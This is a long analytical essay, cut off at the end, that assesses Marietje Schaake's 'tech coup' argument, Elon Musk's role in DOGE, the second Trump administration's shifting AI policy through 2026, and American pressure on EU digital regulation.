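# Marietje Schaake on Tech Oligarchs and the Second Trump Administration

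## Who Schaake is and what she argued before Trump's return

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch former politician who writes about the power of technology companies. Her book *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley* appeared in September 2024, six weeks before Donald Trump won a second term. She uses "tech coup" to mean a gradual transfer of governing power from democratic institutions to technology companies. After the election she applied the idea to the alliance between the new administration and the technology industry, above all to Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and runs the rocket company SpaceX. She also drew conclusions for Europe, which depends on American technology and has laws that American companies dislike.

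Schaake sat in the European Parliament for the liberal party D66 from 2009 to 2019, working on trade, foreign policy and technology. She then took up posts at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center and its Institute for Human-Centered AI. In *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?* (2024), a Chicago Booth Review podcast episode with the journalist Bethany McLean and the economist Luigi Zingales, she said she went to Stanford to understand the politics of Silicon Valley and described her outlook as a minority one on campus. Her author page at Just Security lists a column in the Financial Times and a seat on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising on international rules.

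In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, picked independent experts, including Schaake, to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists her as chair of Working Group 4 on the title page of its safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Her chapter concerns only the few firms with the most advanced models, most of them American. So when Schaake defends Europe's AI rules against American companies and officials, she is partly defending her own drafting, which is a reason for some caution about her judgment of the rules. It matters much less for the thesis of her book, which she finished before the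 drafting began.

### How the coup works

In *Resisting the Tech Coup* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview from the week her book was published, Schaake describes both a power grab and an erosion of government power, rather than a plot. She counts small firms as well as giants among the beneficiaries. Her standard cases include NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, and Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from photographs it collected online.

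The process usually starts when a ministry, police force or city hires a contractor to store data, secure a network or check travellers at a border because the contractor can do it better or sooner. The contractor then accumulates the data and hires the people who understand the system. Officials, locked into the contract, gradually stop knowing how part of their own work is done. Schaake calls the result "a hollowing out of governments' core capabilities" in a passage from her book quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tech Coup*.

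This loss of expertise then leads to more. An agency that no longer understands its systems can't judge the next offer, and Schaake told Hendrix that vendors pitch their new products as the cure for that ignorance. Fewer skilled people want to work for such an agency, and its rules fall further behind. Eventually, executives whom nobody elected or can dismiss make choices of public importance. Her example in Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024) is Musk deciding who in Ukraine could use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, during the war with Russia.

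Two of her other cases show that the mechanism varies. She told Stanford HAI that police in many jurisdictions aren't allowed to hack a suspect's phone, so they hire a company to do it. The state gains a power the law denied it without giving up any it wanted to keep. Citizens lose, because they can't hold the contractor to the rules that bind the police. Her proposed remedy, a "public accountability extension", would make any technology company doing a government's work subject to the transparency and accountability laws that bind that government.

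The second case comes from the Netherlands, where part-time city councillors had to decide whether to allow very large data centres on their land. Schaake said companies often bid for such sites under a pseudonym, and no standard obliged them to report how much power or water they would use. The councillors faced the lawyers, accountants and PR firms of billion-dollar companies. The council had outsourced nothing and kept its full legal authority, but it lacked the information to use that authority well. With spyware, satellites and data centres alike, a private party knows or controls something that officials need, but this happens for different reasons in each case and would require different remedies.

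"Coup" is therefore a loose fit, since governments themselves handed over much of the power. Asked on a Brookings podcast in October 2025 what made it a coup and not just a disruption, Schaake cited both outsourcing and the power grab. The word conveys her view that the outcome is illegitimate, but it is less useful for showing who she thinks is responsible, which she makes quite clear elsewhere.

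### Who let it happen

Schaake blames both American parties. In a passage McLean and Zingales read out, she describes thirty years of US technology policy, "from Clinton to Biden", as "deferential treatment and abdication of responsibility". This came partly from idealism about the internet and partly from self-interest, since officials wanted the surveillance tools too, and many of them went on to lobby for the industry.

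Schaake had made this diagnosis before 2024, so she did not devise it to explain Trump's second victory. Hendrix (2021), in *US and EU need a pro-democratic consensus on how to govern technology*, summarises an essay Schaake published as Joe Biden took office that faulted both American and European leaders for letting companies build services that disrupted democracy.

Zingales raised the strongest objection to it. States, unlike companies, can imprison people, so giving governments more control over data and speech may do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. He pointed out that Pegasus is dangerous mainly because governments use it. Elected majorities also make bad technology policy, as when Republican presidents with a democratic mandate restricted stem-cell research in the United States. He would rather make companies liable in court for the harm they do.

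Schaake answered that regulation can bind governments as well, as data protection law does, and that liability also needs public rules, because someone has to define when a company is liable. Her main point was that voters can undo a bad law through the process that made it, but have no such process for undoing a decision by a platform's owner. "If innovation suffers but democracy wins, is that so bad?" she asked. Zingales told McLean afterwards that he found her answers on managing innovation less than compelling, because industry can easily capture agencies. He has a point about agencies, but her argument about reversibility still holds, at least for countries where elections still change policy.

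Her account also leaves unsettled whether governments have lost the ability to control technology companies or only the will. The "hollowing out" passage implies that they have lost the ability. But asked in Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…* what democracies could learn from China, whose surveillance she rejects as a model, she replied that a state can make a huge difference if it chooses to assert itself. The answer affects how soon governments could act, because lost expertise takes years to rebuild, while the next election could produce a missing majority in Congress. The reviewer in Stanford Social Innovation Review complained that she offers little advice on how to muster political will, and according to Zingales, she says in the book that she leaves feasibility aside.

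### The European laws she had in mind

Three EU laws come up throughout her work. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online intermediaries, from hosting firms to social networks, to act on illegal content that users report. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Centre for European Reform notes include threats to democracy. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the few companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", such as Apple and Google, to give rivals fair access to their platforms. Fines can reach 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. The AI Act covers those who develop or use AI systems, with stricter duties for higher risks. The maximum fine for a banned use is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, and for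 developers of general-purpose models it is €15 million or 3%.

Schaake had left the Parliament before it passed any of the three. She told Hendrix in 2024 that they were steps in the right direction but patchy, that hardly any of them dealt directly with power, and that it would take five to ten years to know whether they worked. She was harsher about the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, which took effect in 2018. She called its enforcement "deeply disappointing" on the Chicago Booth podcast.

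### What the election changed

During the campaign, Schaake treated Musk as confirmation of an old worry. In *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI* (Albergotti, 2024), an interview Semafor published eleven days before the vote, she said she used to ask people to imagine a technology executive who put his money and platform behind a political agenda. They told her she watched too many movies. "And now we have Elon Musk," she said. She also insisted that governments needed checks, because they too had shown their worst instincts with technology.

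Hendrix recalled that early in Biden's term Schaake had seemed ambivalent about whether his technology policy would differ enormously from Trump's. Schaake confirmed that her expectations had been low and attributed this to Congress. She thought Biden himself had a stronger vision of curbing the large companies than any president before him. Her January 2021 essay reads as somewhat more hopeful. In it, she wrote that American sentiment seemed to be moving towards the EU's, though nobody had yet chosen to cooperate.

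By September 2024 she was calling Biden's executive order on spyware much more far-reaching than anything the EU had done, and she considered his order on AI the most a president could do without new laws. With Congress stuck, she placed her hopes in the courts, the states and federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. These views are hard to reconcile with a verdict of unbroken "abdication" from Clinton to Biden. The fairest reading is that she saw a real difference in intent between Biden and Trump but only a modest one in what either could get done.

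After the election, Schaake said in WBUR's *Silicon Valley’s reign over tech, money and politics* on 25 November 2024 that she no longer expected regulation or forceful competition cases from Washington. She cited Trump's choice of Brendan Carr as the opposite of Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair. She had the agency wrong, because Trump had picked Carr for the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees broadcasting and telecoms. Her forecast was also too sweeping, since Trump's FTC took Meta, the owner of Facebook, to trial in April 2025 in a case it had inherited.

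Otherwise she presented the election result as a continuation. She said Trump's partnership with Musk, whom he had by then chosen to help run a cost-cutting effort, was "making visible this power grab". She warned listeners not to let it distract them, because companies exercise most of their power out of sight, by building the systems that others rely on. She did see a change in the outlook of a few very powerful people. Silicon Valley's libertarians had once been underdogs who wanted better privacy or an alternative to the big banks. Some of them now led the dominant companies and regarded democratic institutions as an obstacle, which in her view explained their agreement with Trump. She wasn't sure the agreement would last, given the characters involved. The programme's host, Meghna Chakrabarti, called these men an oligarchy, a word Schaake did not use in that conversation.

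Her example of where this attitude leads was Brazil. A judge investigating an attempt to overturn the country's election had ordered X to take down accounts. Musk called the order censorship and refused. When Brazilian internet providers cut off X, by her account, he encouraged people to reach it through Starlink, using one of his companies to get around a ruling against another. The court froze assets and Musk gave in, a point Schaake herself stressed. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, the other guest, agreed about the arrogance but thought the episode showed how states would respond in future, by demanding local offices and seizing what they could reach. He added that SpaceX depends on US government money. Brazil fits the view that states lack the will to restrain tech companies better than the view that they have lost the ability, because a single determined court made Musk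 comply.

Between early December and the inauguration on 20 January 2025, Schaake told Context that she was very worried about the "synergy" between particular corporate interests and the presidency, and that she would have said exactly the same about Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent. That principle matches the book, but she had applied it less evenly on WBUR, where she mentioned Harris's wealthy Californian donors as a reason not to exaggerate the industry's turn to Trump. By her own standard, those donors were also part of the problem, though a smaller part, because none of them had Musk's combination of a platform, a satellite network and a promised role in government.

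She also told Context that Europe should expect American pressure to go easy on companies close to Trump, and that member states would be tempted to make their own deals with him. She had said on WBUR that her general aim of restoring the primacy of democratic government had become "a whole lot harder". She later went further in her book. GCN Press, in *Should We Regulate Big Tech?*, quotes a passage that must date from after the election, in which Schaake writes that "the word coup may not quite cover the full extent of the takeover". In September she had described a slow erosion that both parties had allowed, but she now wrote of a merger between American politics and narrow business interests that sidestepped the rule of law altogether.

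## Her case against Elon Musk's role in government

At Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk sat in the front row. Three weeks later, Schaake told Hari Sreenivasan in a PBS interview that she found it "very opportunistic" of them to join that crowd.

Trump created DOGE by executive order the same day. Judge Tanya Chutkan sets out the details in *State of New Mexico, et al. v. Elon Musk, et al* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Trump renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology office dating from 2014, and created a temporary organisation within it, due to end on 4 July 2026. He ordered agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, and to set up DOGE teams in their agencies. Musk became a "special government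 employee", a category for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year.

Over the following months his team cancelled contracts, grants and leases, and close to 140,000 federal employees accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay, according to *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026). Musk left at the end of May 2025, when his 130 days were up. DOGE claims to have saved $215 billion of the $2 trillion originally promised. The government spends about $7 trillion a year.

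Schaake made her case in early 2025 on PBS and in Just Security's *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump*. She accused Musk of holding power without a mandate or congressional approval, accessing sensitive government data, making decisions about agencies that regulate his own companies, and using his wealth and X to help far-right parties in Europe. These charges need different kinds of evidence, and some hold up better than others.

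### Power without confirmation

Under the US Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officers, but not advisers. The legal question is therefore whether Musk only gave advice or also made decisions.

Fourteen states sued, alleging that Musk was making the decisions himself. They said he directed DOGE staff in at least 17 agencies, reported only to Trump, and threatened to call federal marshals when officials at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) tried to keep his team out of secure areas. The government answered that presidents have always had informal advisers, and that the Appointments Clause concerns only a person's formal legal authority. Chutkan rejected this argument on 27 May 2025. She wrote that it would allow a president to appoint "a King who exercises preeminent authority over the entire nation" and no court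 could object. The government also argued that properly appointed officials might have approved whatever Musk's team did. This defence is stronger, because an older precedent allows staff to plan and carry out a policy if the responsible official adopts it. Chutkan replied that the states described the reverse, with Musk giving the orders and the officials obeying. But she was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to treat the allegations as true.

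Other judges have gone further. In March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Musk had probably bypassed the clause when he dismantled USAID, CBS News reported, though an appeals court suspended Chuang's order within two weeks. According to Bloomberg's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026), Colleen McMahon, a judge in New York, ruled in May 2026 that DOGE officials had no authority to direct about $100 million in cuts to humanities grants, some of which they had chosen with ChatGPT's help. Her ruling is the strongest support for Schaake's charge, but it concerns Musk's staff and one small agency. The cases about Musk's own position were still pending that spring.

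Schaake also complained that nobody could hold DOGE to account, and the record clearly supports her. The administration maintains that DOGE only advised the president and so need not answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear that argument (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records*). By then a watchdog group had spent more than a year and a half in court trying to get DOGE's papers, and the temporary organisation no longer existed.

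### Access to government data

The states listed ten agencies whose secure systems DOGE had entered, including the Treasury office that pays social security benefits, tax refunds and federal wages. According to their complaint, DOGE staff threatened the acting Treasury secretary with "legal risk" after he refused to halt payments, and he was soon on administrative leave.

DOGE's use of the access is harder to establish. Musk boasted on X that his team was "rapidly shutting down" illegal payments. Yet a federal judge dismissed one of the main Treasury cases in September 2026, partly for lack of evidence that DOGE had withheld payments, according to Moore (2026), in *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended*, on the conservative site RedState. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a challenge to that access continued. But a proposed class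 action over federal employees' personal data is going ahead, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

Schaake warned of "potential abuse of power". The Ash Center's *Efficiency − or empire* describes the worst case, in which Musk feeds government data into Grok, his company's AI model, and gains an unmatched ability to predict the economy and model how people vote. None of these lawsuits shows that he did so. In her argument, the access itself is wrong, because citizens gave the state their data under rules about who could see it, and Trump's order overrode any earlier executive orders and regulations that stood in DOGE's way.

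### Deciding about his own regulators

On PBS, Schaake said Musk was making "so-called efficiency" decisions about bodies that directly oversee his companies. She added that he didn't have to give up authority over those companies and wasn't subject to the ethics rules that apply to official appointees.

She was only half right about the rules. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, does cover special government employees. It forbids them to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, unless the appointing official grants a waiver. But people who need Senate confirmation must also publish their finances, and they usually agree to sell assets or resign from company posts before the vote. Musk faced no vote and went on running Tesla and SpaceX, and the White House said his financial disclosure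 would stay confidential. The criminal law is also narrow. A contract or an investigation is a particular matter, but a decision to shrink a whole agency may well not be. Only the Justice Department can bring a case, and in 2025 its officials worked for the president who had picked Musk.

Sreenivasan asked Schaake about Trump's assurance that there was no cause for concern and that, if a conflict of interest arose, "we won't let him get near it". Schaake replied that Trump had said many inaccurate things before, which is a reason for doubt but a weak argument. There is a stronger argument in what Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on 5 February 2025. She explained that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left Musk to decide whether he had one.

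Two days later his aides entered the headquarters of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and payment companies. In November 2024 the bureau had extended its supervision to payment apps handling more than 50 million transactions a year. On 28 January 2025 X had announced a partnership with Visa to launch a payment service, X Money. The bureau didn't yet supervise X, but it would have if the service had grown as Musk hoped. According to the states, his aides began going through sensitive personnel and financial records, the bureau's website went down, and Musk posted the bureau's initials on X with "RIP". On 10 February the acting director, Russell Vought, told all staff to stop work.

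This is a very clear conflict of interest, but it is much weaker as proof that Musk's business interests drove the decision. Vought gave the order to stop work, Republicans had wanted to abolish the bureau for years, and Congress repealed the rule on payment apps that spring. The bureau might have fared just as badly if Musk had never considered moving money through X. Conflict-of-interest rules exclude people with a stake in a decision because outsiders can rarely tell whether that stake drove it. Nobody excluded Musk, so Schaake has the stronger argument on this charge even though she can't show that he profited.

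### The far right in Europe

Of her charges against Musk, the one about Europe depends least on his job in Washington. He endorsed the AfD, Germany's main far-right party, in December 2024, interviewed its leader on X in January and spoke by video at its campaign launch. The party doubled its share of the vote to about 21% in the election on 23 February. It had polled close to that level before Musk took an interest, so his effect on the result was probably small.

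Schaake also mentioned his "personal wealth", but she named no payment, and German parties may not accept large donations from foreigners outside the EU. The more serious claim is that X's algorithms systematically amplified far-right content during the German campaign. Courtney Radsch made it as host of the Brookings podcast *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025). Schaake treated the German case as an established example, though neither of them cited a measurement. Newspaper owners endorse parties too, but readers can discount an endorsement they see, which they can't do with a change to the ranking of posts that the owner never discloses.

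### Executives who supply the state

Schaake said on PBS that executives who held no post in DOGE also have a conflict of interest when governments depend on their companies. Many of these companies sell governments cloud computing, software and protection against hackers, and learn a great deal about the state in the process.

A supplier has no official duty, in the legal sense, to betray. Schaake describes something closer to leverage, in which a president listens more carefully to someone whose company keeps his ministries running. Her own example doesn't quite fit, because Zuckerberg, who asked Trump for help against European competition fines, runs a company that depends on advertising rather than government contracts. His case suggests that access to the president matters more than contracts.

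By October 2025 the distinction between supplier and official had become less clear. Schaake complained on the podcast that technology companies were "even deploying people in the US armed services". That June the army had commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, as part-time lieutenant colonels. Supplier employees who also hold a military rank do have an official duty, so her original charge applies to them directly.

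### Whether it was a coup

Schaake told Just Security that events in Washington "may be going beyond a coup". The obvious objection is that an elected president chose Musk, announced the choice a week after the election and could dismiss him at any time. Musk's account supports this objection. He said he had asked Trump several times whether he was sure about shutting down USAID, and "the answer was yes".

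Schaake told Sreenivasan that the word "coup" was already justified before Trump's return, and that the alliance with him was "just the next phase". The political scientist Seth Masket defended the word differently in a passage quoted by The Nation (2025). He argued that Musk was a private citizen taking control of government offices, and "that is a coup". His argument fails as it stands because Musk was a government employee, though an unusual one.

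This keeps the word but makes it unclear who took power from whom. In her older cases, officials lose control to a contractor, whereas Musk used the president's power at DOGE, with the president's approval, against agencies that Congress had created and funded. Most of the power Congress lost in 2025 went to the White House. If the judges who ruled against DOGE are right, there was a breach, but Trump could have committed it through an adviser who owned no companies.

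Christopher Wink raised a different objection in an opinion piece for The Philadelphia Inquirer. *It's not a Musk coup, it's arrogance and founder blindness* (Wink, 2025) portrayed Musk as a brilliant engineer who misunderstands democracy. UnHerd (2025) offered a harsher version, quoting a Trump adviser who called Musk "a one-man wrecking ball". Later events fit this reading fairly well. In December 2025 Musk called DOGE "a little bit successful" and said he would rather have worked at his companies, because then "they wouldn't have been burning the cars", meaning the Teslas protesters had set on fire.

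Schaake could accept much of this. Her book describes a transfer of power that requires no plan, and Wink himself accepted that an unelected adviser appeared to be disregarding Congress. If Musk acted out of arrogance, that would change our opinion of him, but the agencies would be in the same state. That explanation weakens only her stronger remark to Just Security about "a corporate agenda", because an agenda has to be intended.

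### After the quarrel

Within a week of Musk's farewell in the Oval Office, he and Trump were insulting each other in public. Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then took it back. In *Damage Elon Musk faces from his Trump feud is just getting started*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2025) expected his businesses to suffer.

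In *From currency to defence, from rights to politics* (Carducci, 2026), Fabio Carducci of the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore asked Schaake whether Musk's exit changed anything. She answered, "It is a structural problem." She said everything in her book was already urgent before Trump's re-election, and that technology and cryptocurrency investors still had key roles. She named David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, and Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, who she said was "behind the scenes".

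Some of what DOGE built did outlast Musk. Several of its staff moved to the National Design Studio, a White House office that redesigns government websites under the Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, a friend of Musk's. The renamed Digital Service is still recruiting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) describes DOGE's people as embedded in the government. But a team redesigning websites is weak evidence of a takeover, and agencies had begun to reassert their authority. The Environmental Protection Agency amended its agreement with DOGE to state explicitly that DOGE employees there reported to the agency's head.

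The quarrel itself is better evidence for her. Each man's first threat was to cut off something the other needed, and neither carried it out. The government could not easily replace SpaceX, whether or not Musk and Trump were on good terms. Calling the problem structural creates a difficulty for her, though. If it existed before Trump and continues without Musk, then the months in which Musk ran DOGE, which made her warning famous, were unusual and are rather weak evidence about the normal case.

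### Who is using whom

Schaake has also changed her mind about what the executives want. Early in 2025 she told Farsight, a Danish futures magazine, that they were using state power to dismantle the state. She found it hard to discern any doctrine and said "it just seems like naked capitalism." By October she saw a "power hunger" and an aspiration to disrupt states and democracy as well as markets. In the interview with Carducci she spoke of "deeply anti-democratic, anti-European ideas", such as "network states" (communities that form online and then seek territory and recognition), cities with their own rules, and governments run by a chief executive instead of an elected leader.

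People in Silicon Valley promote these ideas, but she didn't say which members of the administration hold them or connect them to any decision. Her older explanation accounts for more of what happened. She accuses Zuckerberg of changing company policy to suit Trump, and he seems to be protecting his business. She said herself that the more companies please the president, the more they expect to benefit. She also called this corruption, which is a much more serious charge, but gave no specific case.

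Carducci asked who was using whom. Schaake said she found it difficult to see where the power lay, and that either answer was "very bad for democracy". Her own observations support both answers. She told Radsch that Trump had intervened personally in American companies, taking a stake in one and forcing the sale of another to a friend, which does not suggest that the industry controls him. Musk returned to politics after the quarrel. *Trump has been cut down to size* (Catzeflis, 2026) reports that Musk was the biggest donor of the 2026 midterm elections and spent $474 million on two races in Texas, both of which he lost. The historian Quinn Slobodian thinks the technology giants have merged with Trump's state but that this could soon reverse, according to *Quinn Slobodian über Trump und Big Tech* (Moll, 2026).

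Schaake is right that citizens lose whether Trump is using the technology executives or they are using him, but what citizens should do depends on which is true. If Trump is using the executives, the urgent task is to restore the limits on presidential power, and new rules for technology companies would not solve most of the problem. If the executives are using him, they can do the same with his successor. So far, the president has had the upper hand whenever the two sides have openly clashed.

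## Her criticism of US AI policy and of pressure on European law

Trump and most technology executives wanted much the same AI policy in 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy on 11 February at an international summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said in a speech welcomed in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's pledge on safe and trustworthy AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, according to Adamson and Madhani's *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025).

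The AI Action Plan followed in July. In it, the White House asked agencies to find rules that held AI back and told the FTC to review investigations opened under Biden. It also wanted to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks, according to Velliet (2026) in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French think tank Ifri. The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold money from states that passed them.

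### What she thinks the change costs

Schaake told Just Security that American leadership on AI would have to start with rules at home, and that without that leadership, global efforts to govern AI would weaken and non-democratic governments would shape them more easily. The Paris summit is consistent with her view, since China signed the pledge there and the United States did not. But the pledge was not binding, so it is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

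The White House also worries about Chinese influence. According to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), it uses the plan to accuse the UN, the OECD and the G7 of promoting burdensome regulation, and to claim that Chinese companies have influenced some of such bodies' agendas. Schaake would respond to Chinese influence by negotiating common rules. The administration would rather export complete packages of American chips, models and software, so American standards spread with the products. This could counter China, but it gives the countries that buy the packages no say over how safe the models are.

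Schaake also expected companies to behave worse. Early in 2025 she told Farsight that they "feel emboldened to do things their own way" and would neither help create legal limits nor respect them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but in Paris he dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe. Most of the large American developers, including OpenAI, still signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which Schaake's group had drafted. By October she was citing the signatures as proof that companies will follow European law to reach European customers, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier forecast.

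Schaake argued for rules to address both present-day discrimination and disinformation and the future danger of "breakaway AI systems", though people who worry about one of these dangers often treat the other as a distraction. She pointed out that the heads of AI companies had themselves warned that the technology could end humanity.

### The administration's case

Vance argued in Paris that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that if rules cripple Western companies, autocracies will supply the world's AI. It also said that layers of regulation had already left Europe with few technology companies of its own. Officials also argue against state laws, saying that developers can't work under fifty sets of rules.

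The argument that regulation favors incumbents is awkward for Schaake because she objects to a few companies having too much power, and large firms can afford compliance departments that small ones can't. However, the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply only to developers of the most advanced models, so they don't affect most start-ups. The argument about China is less persuasive because it can be made against any rule, so it is little help in judging a particular one. Velliet notes that American companies have also used it against rules on data collection and competition since the late 2010s.

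Schaake still accepted, as she had in 2024, that innovation might suffer. "We will pay a price," she told Farsight.

### Whether America was "lost"

In *“The Tech Coup:” Expert Warns of Silicon Valley’s Influence on Washington*, the February 2025 PBS interview in which she attacked Musk's role, Schaake said that on legislation "we've basically lost the United States for the foreseeable future." Taken literally, this was wrong within months. In May, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. In September, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans.

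She was presumably thinking of broader federal laws, and her forecast about those held longer. But she didn't foresee that the White House would change course without such a law. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Until then, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a "sharp change".

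On 2 June Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine the most advanced AI models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing" (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). Six weeks later, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

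Officials have kept much of this scheme secret. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that they planned to share the details of the testing framework only with selected companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an accord with the industry in late September, and that Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December the force had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

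Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three more serious attempts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

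Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which Hashim thinks would in effect make the administration's current practice law. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. It has one Republican sponsor, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will need Trump's signature unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override a veto.

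So "lost" was too final, although Congress still hasn't passed a law on the most advanced models. The 2026 policy has given the government more power over the companies, as Schaake wanted, but through private requests and unpublished criteria. Her book asks for public rules that citizens can read and contest in court. A company that loses access to a model under a secret framework can't easily read the rules or contest them.

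### Pressure on Brussels

Schaake told Just Security that Vance, as a candidate, had threatened to end American security guarantees if the EU regulated more of Musk's companies. Vance's remark in September 2024 was narrower. He said American support for NATO should depend on the alliance being "pro-free speech", Velliet writes. Vance was reacting to a letter in which Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of the DSA, reminded Musk of X's obligations. He was talking about X and presented the condition as a matter of principle. But the letter was about European law, so Schaake was right about the practical meaning, which was that Europe might lose American protection if it enforced its rules on X.

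In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the EU's competition fines were almost like a tariff and that the US government should defend its technology companies. On PBS, Schaake described this as using the government "as a lever for individual business interest".

Six weeks after the podcast, on 21 February, Trump signed a memorandum against "foreign extortion" of American companies. Stieffatre reported in *Trump administration aggravates tensions with EU over digital regulations* that it threatened tariffs in response to fines and digital taxes, and that the White House singled out the DMA and the DSA. Officials were also to examine whether EU or British policies led American companies to censor speech.

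Washington had complained about European digital rules for decades. Barack Obama called the EU's response to Google and Facebook a mask for protectionism in 2015, and Trump's first administration investigated digital taxes in 2020. Biden's officials tried to weaken EU laws while seeking tougher rules at home. Zuckerberg was therefore asking for something the government already tended to do, although the timing suggests that it acted at his request. The second Trump administration made a wider range of threats and was more willing to carry them out.

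In August 2025, a month after the EU and the United States agreed a trade deal, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that "attack our incredible American tech companies". The State Department had already told its embassies in Europe to lobby against the DSA. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the EU would have to relax its technology rules if it wanted lower steel tariffs. Threats to their exports give steel producers and winemakers, who have no stake in how X moderates posts, a reason to lobby their own governments. That winter, French wine and spirits producers lobbied against a higher tax on digital services.

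The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. The next day Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau posted that European countries could not look to the United States for security while they undermined American security through the EU. Vance had set this condition earlier, but Landau stated it as a serving official. On 23 December the State Department denied entry to Breton and to four people from organisations that campaign against disinformation and online hate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex" and said he could add more names.

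In February 2026 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the second of two reports that gave the names and email addresses of Commission staff who enforce the rules. That month the State Department put up freedom.gov, a site meant to show Europeans material that their own governments have banned. It displayed only the words "freedom is coming" when Velliet was writing in spring 2026.

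### Is the DSA censorship?

National laws and other EU laws, not the DSA, define which speech is illegal. The DSA requires platforms to act on users' reports and to give reasons when they remove something. The person who posted it can appeal to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body or go to court. Governments may not require platforms to monitor everything that users post.

Each year, the very large services must look for "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights such as free expression. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce these risks, for instance by changing how they rank posts.

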